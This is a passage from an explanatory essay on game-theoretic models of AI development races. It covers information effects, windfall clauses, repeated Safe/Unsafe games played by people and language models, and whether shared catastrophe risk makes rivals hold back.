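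The most surprising pattern in the table is that knowledge raises the risk, which is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows nothing has to allow for the possibility that it is ahead and would be gambling for no reason. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to gamble. If teams already know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can lower the risk. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, two teams run a 78 percent risk if each knows only its own capability, but a 67 percent risk if they know everything about each other.

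Armstrong and colleagues wrote that AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state of ignorance, because they knew their own resources but had no idea how hard the problem was. Companies now test their models constantly and can compare the results with those of rivals' released models, which puts them nearer the bottom of the table. Going back to secrecy would make it harder for teams to build enough trust for an agreement, an effect the table does not show.

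### When luck matters

In the original race, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, which changes the finding about information. Their model has two countries and a quantity called decisiveness, which sets how reliably the higher score wins. A country whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73 percent when it is 5, and 98 percent when it is 20.

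Luck makes countries more careful, because cutting safety no longer guarantees a win. A country that learns a rival is close is also less tempted to gamble, while one that learns it is far behind may still give up. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, full knowledge of rivals is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below that.

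They expect races to become more decisive as the path to the technology becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It later tested a bomb even though physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. If AI companies are now confident that more computing power and more automated research will give them better models, their race may also have entered its dangerous stage.

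The paper's other historical cases are less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed they were far behind and began building quickly. According to the paper, reliable information about Soviet strength could have prevented this race. But the Americans kept building after they learned in 1961 that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000.

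Narrowing the gap between competitors can also make a race either safer or more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a state that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. Between bitter rivals, a capable state may take the risk while it is still behind, so letting it catch up can make everyone safer. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees to stay out of one dangerous field. When the rewards for being first are high, this bargain works only for some sizes of gap.

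Gan considers a race in which companies know more than each other's capability levels, because every company immediately publishes its discoveries about AI capabilities. In Armstrong's model, two equally capable teams that know they are equal take no precautions, because either can still pull ahead by cutting corners. In Gan's model, nobody can pull ahead, because rivals immediately get whatever the extra speed produced. Companies therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Sharing all discoveries can thus make a race safe even though knowing a rival's exact strength can make it dangerous. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this, because it comes late and companies withhold some research. Publication also helps competitors abroad.

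### Sharing the winnings

Teams would have less reason to cut corners if losing were less painful. One way to soften the loss is a *windfall clause*, a company's promise to give away a large part of its profits if they ever become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed it mainly to spread the benefits of AI and cushion people who lose their jobs. The suggested rates work like income tax: nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above. In the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

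*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race. Suppose again that the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, and that both teams value a donated dollar at 80 cents, whichever team donates it. If the winner has promised to donate 65 percent of its profits, a safe win is worth 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.87. The loser values the profits its rival keeps at half and the donations at 80 percent, so losing is worth about 0.70, or about 80 percent as much as winning. This has the same effect as lowering enmity to 0.2, and the leader can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87, even though it donates most of its profits.

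The effect is much smaller at the rates O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. Giving away a tenth of profits lowers the risk from 60 percent to about 57 percent. Even a company whose profits equalled half of world output would owe only about 44 percent of them, which would leave the risk at about 35 percent.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first. They find that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, and that they would seldom want to leave once they learned who was ahead. But a leader that can already be completely safe without losing its lead has nothing to gain from the clause.

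All this assumes that the winner keeps its word. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company could use loopholes or creative accounting, or simply refuse to pay. A company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Some would prefer that governments tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but argue that a clause needs only the companies' consent and can send money across borders.

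*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises the more basic objection that, in practice, the winning company's managers would decide where the money goes. A chief executive who owned a tenth of the company might give up half of the income from that stake and gain control over half of the company's profits, to spend on favourite causes. Rival executives who disliked those causes would then be even more anxious to win. Bova and colleagues assume that winner and loser value the donations equally, which is plausible only if they have agreed on the recipients. The essay therefore recommends fixing the beneficiaries in advance, preferably the same ones for every company.

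The companies have so far announced nothing close to such a clause. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) describes the figure as a minimum. OpenAI had reportedly proposed giving between 1 and 5 percent of its equity to an American public wealth fund (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) notes that the companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries, which the essay identifies as a likely source of trouble. In the example above, if both teams pledged 5 percent, the risk would fall from 60 percent to 58 percent.

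The promise may also be getting more expensive to make. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost of signing at about $650 million, assuming a company had a 1 percent chance of such profits. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion in 2026, so its shareholders would probably give up far more by signing now.

### Where the assumptions matter

The model's race has a single winner, unlike today's AI market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chains, reports that a dozen suppliers share the use of leading models on the platform OpenRouter, and the largest has 19 percent. A company that can do good business in third place should have low enmity, so the model implies it should be fairly careful. But these figures cover one platform at one moment, and they describe products that nobody expects to decide the race permanently. If the first company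 to automate its research left the others far behind, enmity could rise quickly.

Losers of the race can cause accidents too, as the Hugging Face breach showed. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, risk rises because each side then controls only part of the danger and benefits less from its own care.

In the model, each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. In practice, some safety work makes up for the time it takes, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files. Suppose safety slows a team down only once it exceeds 0.5. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can then reach a safety of 0.7, and the risk falls from 60 percent to 30. Competition no longer pushes safety below 0.5, but it still reduces the precautions that customers don't notice, which may include the ones that matter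 most for preventing a catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few competitors, giving each company more resources can make AI safer, because it can then spend more on both speed and safety. The effect reverses when there are many competitors. A limit on computing power could therefore make AI safer or less safe, depending on how many companies are racing.

The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their choices are, which no AI company does. Suppose both teams believe that a disaster is half as likely as it really is. At the same lead and enmity, the second team would undercut the leader whenever it could, so the leader could set its safety no higher than 0.2 without being overtaken. The true risk would be 80 percent, but both teams would think it was 40 percent. If teams disagree about the danger, the one that underestimates it most will tend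 to take the fewest precautions, which improves its chance of winning.

Finally, each team chooses only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which teams gradually cut their precautions in response to one another, but their model covers only the end of that process. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that the model therefore cannot address whether teams can observe each other and coordinate over time. In a longer race, information may help rivals stop, as in the stag hunt. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change their speed at any moment, and at intermediate levels of danger they may settle into either racing or holding back.

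## How rivals respond to each other in repeated race games

Companies that compete repeatedly can retaliate. If one cuts corners, its rival can do the same in the next round, and that prospect may keep both careful. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who begin by cooperating and then copy their opponent's last move often do well, and cooperation can spread. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied whether the same thing happens in a race to build AI and found that it does not when the race is short. Two studies from 2026 then had people and language models play a version of their game.

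### The Safe and Unsafe game

Two developers must each complete a number of steps, for example 100, to reach a large prize. In every round both choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs 1 and moves a developer forward by one step. Unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward by 1.5 steps. Each round also brings in market revenue of 4, which the two share in proportion to their speed. That gives these payoffs for a single round:

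| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A developer gains more by playing Unsafe, whatever its rival does, but it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. A developer that always plays Unsafe runs the full risk, and one that plays it in half the rounds runs half the risk. In the basic version of the game, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk.

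Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate whoever earns more and occasionally try another strategy at random, rather than working out the best one. Some always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and some are copiers, who start with Safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

When the prize is 10,000, the revenue from each round hardly matters. Two Safe developers finish together and split the prize. Two Unsafe developers also split it, but they reach it 1.5 times as fast, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round if they avoid a setback. If the risk of a setback is p, they do better than two Safe developers when 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, or when p is below one third.

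Unsafe play can spread at much higher risks than that. If a developer is equally likely to meet a Safe or an Unsafe rival, playing Safe earns it half the prize against the first and nothing against the second, for an average of a quarter. Playing Unsafe earns it the whole prize against the first and half against the second, for an average of three quarters, and it gets there 1.5 times as fast. Unsafe play therefore does better when 0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − p) exceeds 0.25, which is true up to a risk p of 78 percent. If Unsafe play is s times as fast as Safe play, the earlier threshold is 1 − 1/s and this one is 1 − 1/(3s).

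| Risk of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

When the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, imitating each other leads developers to an outcome that is worse for all of them. With five developers, the upper limit rises to 94 percent, because a single Unsafe developer is enough to beat all the Safe ones.

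Copiers do not narrow the range. A copier that meets an Unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and then matches its rival's speed, so it never catches up. It loses the prize because of one bad round, which would matter little in an ordinary repeated game.

### When enforcing safety lowers welfare

If the risk is 20 percent, Unsafe developers earn 1.2 times as much as Safe ones (1.5 × 0.8), and a regulator that made everyone play Safe would lower all their earnings. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only under some conditions and can do harm under others.

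Welfare here means the developers' average payoff. The result for short races still holds if a setback also hurts the other developers, but the model leaves out harm to the public. If each setback also harmed outsiders, then at a 20 percent risk Unsafe play would lose its advantage once that harm exceeded two thirds of what the developer itself stood to win. A catastrophe would harm outsiders far more than that, so the argument against regulation applies to ordinary product failures and gives little guidance about extinction.

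In very long races, developers can be too cautious even by their own standard. If the prize is a million steps away, revenue from each round matters more than winning. Two Safe developers earn 1 each per round and two Unsafe ones earn 2 minus the expected loss from setbacks, so Safe is better for the group only above a risk of 50 percent. But if nobody monitors the developers, copiers can displace Unsafe players at any risk above 25 percent. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in such cases. However, the formula overstates how well copiers do, because it leaves out their risk of a setback when they play Unsafe in reply to a rival.

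A regulator needs to know how large the risk is, and with a new technology it usually doesn't. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models Safe developers who can slow down an Unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research, but lose some of their own speed by doing so. Punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little makes safety spread in the range where the group needs it, but also at low risks, where playing safe reduces everyone's earnings. Safe developers can instead help each other go faster, which avoids this side effect but usually does less to discourage Unsafe play. The paper recommends rewards while the risk is unknown and sanctions once it is clearly high.

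A third option is a binding pledge. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a pledge to play Safe that takes effect only if both rivals sign. A developer that signs and then plays Unsafe loses speed as punishment. A developer that refuses to sign goes unpunished, but signatories play Unsafe against it, so it gains no head start. In simulations with the pledge, Unsafe play prevails when the risk is low and Safe play prevails when it is higher, without a regulator having to measure the risk. When punishment is weak, some developers sign and cheat. The pledge also lets two companies agree, in effect, to both play Unsafe, which is harmless only if their setbacks affect nobody else.

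In the simulations described so far, every developer could compete with every other on equal terms. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers in networks where a few compete with many rivals and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play became much less common at almost all levels of risk and speed. When every developer had the same number of rivals, the network made almost no difference. If competition between real AI companies resembles the unequal networks, regulators might achieve a lot by influencing the few best-connected companies.

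### People in the race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. The software paired players at random and asked each to act for a company in a race for technological supremacy. Each round paid the amounts in the first table above, in units worth 2 pence.

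The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, or £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum.

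Players who stuck to one choice throughout could expect these earnings, in units:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | You Unsafe, rival Safe | You Safe, rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice becomes a stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other. However, players could also switch between rounds, and against someone who always plays Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one round carries a 10 percent risk of a setback but raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99.

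Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's taste for gambling would predict their choices. But players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not help predict how they would race.

The researchers then added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This differs from the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, but risk may have little to do with it, because this group took part later and was 69 percent South African, compared with 23 percent for the 60 percent group. The difference is not statistically significant in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other.

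The rival's last move was a better predictor. Other things being equal, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Some of this may not be copying, because chance will sometimes pair two reckless people, who will look as if they are copying each other even if neither pays attention to the other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect on players who had just chosen Safe shrank by more than half and fell just short of statistical significance.

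The evidence that lagging players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders appeared somewhat more likely than lagging players to choose it again. This is partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to play that way from the start.

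The researchers looked for both patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they did not control what the rivals did. If a computer played the rival and picked its moves at random, any copying still seen would have to be a real response to those moves. The same design could put some players behind by chance and test whether they then take more risks.

### Language models in the same race

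A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) ran the same race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself, at the same three levels of maximum risk. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Four models chose it less often: GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent), Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) and GPT-5.4-nano (54 percent). Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose it more often, from 73 to 83 percent of the time. Most of the seven are small, cheap models and not the best their developers had, although the paper's subtitle describes them as frontier models.

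Pham and colleagues give rates at each risk level for five of the seven. The table sets them beside the rates for people from the second round on, and beside an evolutionary simulation of the experiment in which developers imitate success fairly reliably:

| Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
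| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary simulation | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models played Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models barely changed their play. Claude Opus 5 changed most sharply, playing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The simulation predicts a sudden switch to safety, but people showed no sign of one.

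GPT-5.4-nano resembles people in the table only on average. Individual people's rates ranged from nearly never to nearly always, while most of the models kept to a narrow band. When the researchers sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, people's races appeared in every pattern, while GPT-5-nano's fell almost entirely into three cautious ones. A simple classifier given five rounds of play correctly identified Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97 percent of the time but people only 33 percent of the time, because almost every model plays like some of the people.

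The AI models also differed in what they responded to. In a statistical model of players' choices, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which resembles the finding about people who were lagging. The pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk.

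Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies one day let AI agents decide how fast to go, a sentence in the agents' instructions could affect their choices more than the size of the danger does.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers examined comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model can give a valid answer of "Safe" or "Unsafe" even if it can't work out whether it is winning.

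### From a £2 prize to a real company

Neither study can show how much competition increases recklessness, because every player had a rival. Unsafe moves had higher payoffs in every round, so some people might have chosen them just as often when playing alone. The human experiment varied only the risk, and its most interesting results concern how players reacted to their rivals.

The stakes were also tiny. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes of their time and could earn at most £5 more. Someone who would gamble a couple of pounds might be far more careful with a company, but a trillion-dollar prize might tempt people who wouldn't bother to cheat for £2. We therefore can't use the 56 percent figure to estimate how often an AI company would cut corners.

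The players were anonymous and could not talk, sign an agreement or meet again after the race. Real executives know each other, hire each other's staff and have customers, regulators and courts to worry about. These conditions give them reasons for caution that the players lacked, but also make grudges possible.

The setback rule is the game's largest departure from the danger that worries AI researchers. A setback could hurt only a player who took the risk and then won or tied, so the loser was safe from it. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival plays Unsafe in all nine rounds. A copier finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 units, while a player who matches the rival from the start can expect only 7. If an AI race ended in catastrophe, coming second would not protect anyone, and a risk that falls on everyone may change how rivals behave.

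Players' tendency to copy their rivals is the result most likely to carry over to AI companies, since it also appears in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. If it does, a company's caution would depend partly on what it believes its rivals are doing. Players in the experiment saw their rival's choice after every round. AI companies see when a competitor releases a model, but they seldom see which tests it skipped or which tests it delayed the release to finish, so they can more easily copy each other's speed than each other's caution.

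## Whether fear of a shared disaster makes rivals hold back

Unlike a setback in the Safe and Unsafe game, a loss of control over a very capable AI could destroy a company's rivals along with it. Whether this shared danger makes companies more careful depends largely on how each company expects its rivals to respond if it slows down.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

In a classic arms race, a side that got far enough ahead would win. Katja Grace argues in a 2023 TIME essay that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so a side that rushes can lose by doing so. She adds that the right choice depends on details that the arms race comparison leaves out, such as how much a slower pace improves safety, how much the danger rises when one more party speeds up, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

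*Against racing to AGI* makes a related case with four payoff tables for two countries. The first describes the world as supporters of racing see it, and each later table changes one number. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Payoff to one country | Supporters' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
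| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff for mutual racing drops from 2 to 1 because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a war that one country starts to stop the other from developing advanced AI first. The payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A rival that is only slightly behind could steal the winning model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. The payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5 because cooperation lowers the risks further and may ease military tension.

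Including the dangers in the payoffs does not end the prisoner's dilemma. By racing, a country still gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Even after the prize shrinks, a country never does worse by racing. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last column, so the result depends on the value assigned to cooperation, which is the number that supporters of racing are most likely to dispute.

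The bottom row is also the same in all four tables, and in each the best response to a rival that races is to race. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. It argues that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to start. It also grants that extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, a difference the tables ignore.

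### A worked example

A game with invented figures can illustrate how bad a disaster has to be before it changes a developer's choice. Winning alone is worth 10 to a developer, sharing the market is worth 5, losing is worth 0, and a disaster leaves each developer with a loss of L. The chance of disaster is 5 percent if both go slowly, 25 percent if one races and 35 percent if both do. Each developer's expected payoff is the prize times the chance of avoiding disaster, minus L times the chance of disaster.

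| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 0.95 × 5 − 0.05L = 4.75 − 0.05L | 0.75 × 0 − 0.25L = −0.25L |
| You race | 0.75 × 10 − 0.25L = 7.5 − 0.25L | 0.65 × 5 − 0.35L = 3.25 − 0.35L |

If the rival slows down, racing is better when 7.5 − 0.25L is more than 4.75 − 0.05L, which means L is below 13.75. If the rival races, racing is better when 3.25 − 0.35L is more than −0.25L, which means L is below 32.5. So whatever the rival does, a developer does better by racing when L is below 13.75 and by slowing down when L is above 32.5. Between those values, each developer does best by matching the other.

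| Cost of disaster (L) | Both slow | You race alone | Both race | You slow alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.25 | 5 | −0.25 | −2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 3.75 | 2.5 | −3.75 | −5 | Stag hunt |
| 40 | 2.75 | −2.5 | −10.75 | −10 | Slowing is always better |

When L is 10, both developers race, even though each expects to end up slightly worse off than if it had lost a race that ended safely. At higher values of L, a developer should slow down if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. That likelihood must be more than 87.5 percent when L is 15, 50 percent when L is 20, and 25 percent when L is 25. The worse the disaster, the less confidence a developer needs in its rival, and if the disaster is bad enough, it should slow down whatever its rival does.

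A developer's choice depends much more on how much danger its own racing adds than on the total danger. In this game, racing adds 20 percentage points to the risk if the rival goes slowly but only 10 if the rival is also racing, which is why there are two thresholds.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, finds a single threshold in a simpler game. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If anyone does, there is some chance that the winner loses control and everyone is doomed. Otherwise, the winner gains what the loser loses. The game is a stag hunt if the chance of doom is above 1 / (1 + k), where k is the loss from doom divided by the gain from winning. The threshold is 10 percent if the loss is 9 times the gain, and 1 percent if it is 99 times the gain.

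*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the safety advocates' own view, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A rival that holds back therefore cannot retaliate, and Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if doom is much more likely than not. The post answers that the probability of doom needed to justify restraint is as high as 50 percent only if doom is no worse than winning is good. One commenter thought some people might value the outcomes that way, because getting superintelligence quickly could let an ageing decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying.

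Ash is right, though, that in this game, if the other side builds, building is always the better reply, however likely doom is. So an agreement is stable only while each side is confident that the other is keeping it.

Some company heads talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, and no company has yet had to choose whether to pause after all its rivals had stopped.

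### A disaster that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared disaster may not slow a race at all, however terrible it is. Two countries are close to having an AI system worth V to whichever deploys it first, and deploying it costs I. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, each country loses D. In the harshest version, the country that comes second gets no part of the prize, which gives these payoffs:

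- Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The same disaster term appears in both, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, whatever the size of D.

Suppose the system is 80 percent likely to be safe. The first country to deploy it spends 10 and gains 20 if it is safe, but each country loses 100 if there is a disaster. The country that goes first expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and the other expects −20. Each would rather be first, so one of them deploys the system even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither did.

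With these numbers, countries start competing to deploy once the prize reaches 12.5. A country with no rival would wait until the prize reached 37.5, and a planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until 62.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster were 1,000, the bottom of the range would stay at 12.5 and the top would rise to 262.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which countries deploy against their own interests, without deterring competing countries from deploying.

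Nuclear deterrence works differently in the model because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −20, so no country would choose an option worth −14.

Both countries would gain by waiting until the system was safer. If they waited until it was 95 percent likely to be safe, the first to deploy would expect 4 and the second −5, so even the loser would do better than the winner does now. But each could then gain by deploying a day before the agreed date. If it expects the other to do that, it should deploy two days early, and so on. With these numbers, the date keeps getting earlier until the system is only 50 percent likely to be safe. Going first is then no better than coming second, and both countries expect −50.

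As in the one-round race, sharing the prize would weaken the temptation to hurry. If the country that came second got 40 percent of the benefits, neither country would hurry until the prize reached 62.5, the same threshold as the planner's. Tan also considers a financial penalty for deploying an uncertified system, which works because it falls only on the country that deploys and so doesn't cancel out. To match the planner's caution, the penalty would have to be twice D, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much if D were the cost of a global catastrophe.

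### Two companies that can both pause

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also models two rivals and a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits, but it finds that they can sometimes hold back without a regulator or a treaty. Each company can move at any speed from a full stop to full speed, and can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily in the background, more slowly than a company at full speed. There is no risk as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time, and in most versions of the model it becomes more likely as the gap widens.

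Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both companies race, each company's profits grow by about 10 percent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, each company's profits grow by about 5 percent. Slowing down together therefore costs each company about 5 percent a year, and is worthwhile for the pair if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5 percent. A company that slows down alone gives up half of its own 20 percent gain, so doing so is worthwhile for it only if the risk is above 10 percent.

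| Yearly risk of disaster above the safe level | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Racing only |
| About 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above about 10% | Pacing, but not racing |

Faster safety research makes restraint easier to justify. If safety research moved at 80 percent of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to about 2 and 4 percent. The paper finds that a greater danger also favours pacing, which is the opposite of Tan's result. It also finds that patience can help, because the worst risks in a race come late.

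The companies may already be above the safe level when they start to worry. Two tied companies will then both stop and wait for safety research to catch up, but only if the gap between their models and the safe level is small enough. While they wait, they give up growth and still face danger from the models they already have. With the same yearly risk of 8 percent and profits discounted at 15 percent a year, they would wait up to about 2.3 years. If the gap grew so large that safety research needed longer than that, they would keep racing because they would no longer have an incentive to wait, even though the danger would be just as large.

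Restraint is harder for a company that is ahead. Under the paper's pacing strategy, the company that is behind keeps going at full speed until it catches up, so the leader has to give up its lead. The leader will do this if it expects both companies to go slowly afterwards, but it may refuse if it expects its rival to keep racing. Slowing down for a rival that never does need not hurt the leader much. In one of the paper's examples, it leaves the leader about 1.5 percent worse off than racing throughout.

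The companies must also be able to see each other's progress. In the model, a company that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts. This secrecy is most harmful when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. At a yearly risk of 8 percent, pacing could continue despite a delay of about eight years, but at 5.5 percent it would break down if the delay were longer than about one year.

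### Why the models disagree

The worked example can reproduce Tan's result with two changes. The first is to set the risk at 35 percent whether one developer races or both do. Against a racing rival, slowing down is then worth −0.35L and racing is worth 3.25 − 0.35L. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so racing is better at any L. But against a rival that slows down, slowing down is still better once L is above about 5.8, so mutual restraint can last. The second change rules this out by making the rival certain to race. The disaster therefore cancels out in Tan's result only if a developer's own caution neither changes the danger nor makes the rival more cautious.

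Tan defends the second condition by treating the race as already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation found in a 2025 model that cooperation becomes stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the players in that model are still deciding whether to start a race, while in Tan's model each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may be true of some rivals, but a model that assumes it can't show whether they would stop if they saw the other side stop.

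*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that fear of a shared disaster would often make rivals hold back. In the paper, the risk depends only on how far the more capable company has advanced. The leader therefore makes the world safer by slowing down, and a rival that overtakes it becomes the leader and faces the same danger. When a company holds back to protect its own future profits, it also gives its rival some protection.

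The models also differ in how winning works. In Tan's model, one country takes the prize in a single irreversible step, so deploying a day early can win everything before the other side responds. In the companies' game, a day at full speed brings a slightly better product and a little more profit. The rival can respond the next day, so a company gains little by cheating if the cheating is quickly discovered.

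Today's market has several competitors, so it looks more like the second game, but it could come to look like Tan's if one company gained a lead that nobody could close. If that happened, a pact made now would have to survive into a period when breaking it would bring far greater gains. In Tan's model, a country that knows its rival is years from being able to deploy also has no reason to hurry. For both reasons, rivals would find it easier to hold back early than late.

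Both models leave out the harm to everyone else. Tan's planner counts only the losses of two countries, and in the other model the two companies lose only their profits. Rivals who hold back for selfish reasons may therefore still take more risk than the public would accept.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

So far we have assumed that both sides know how large the risk is. If each side acts on its own estimate instead, one side with a low estimate can be enough to restart the race.

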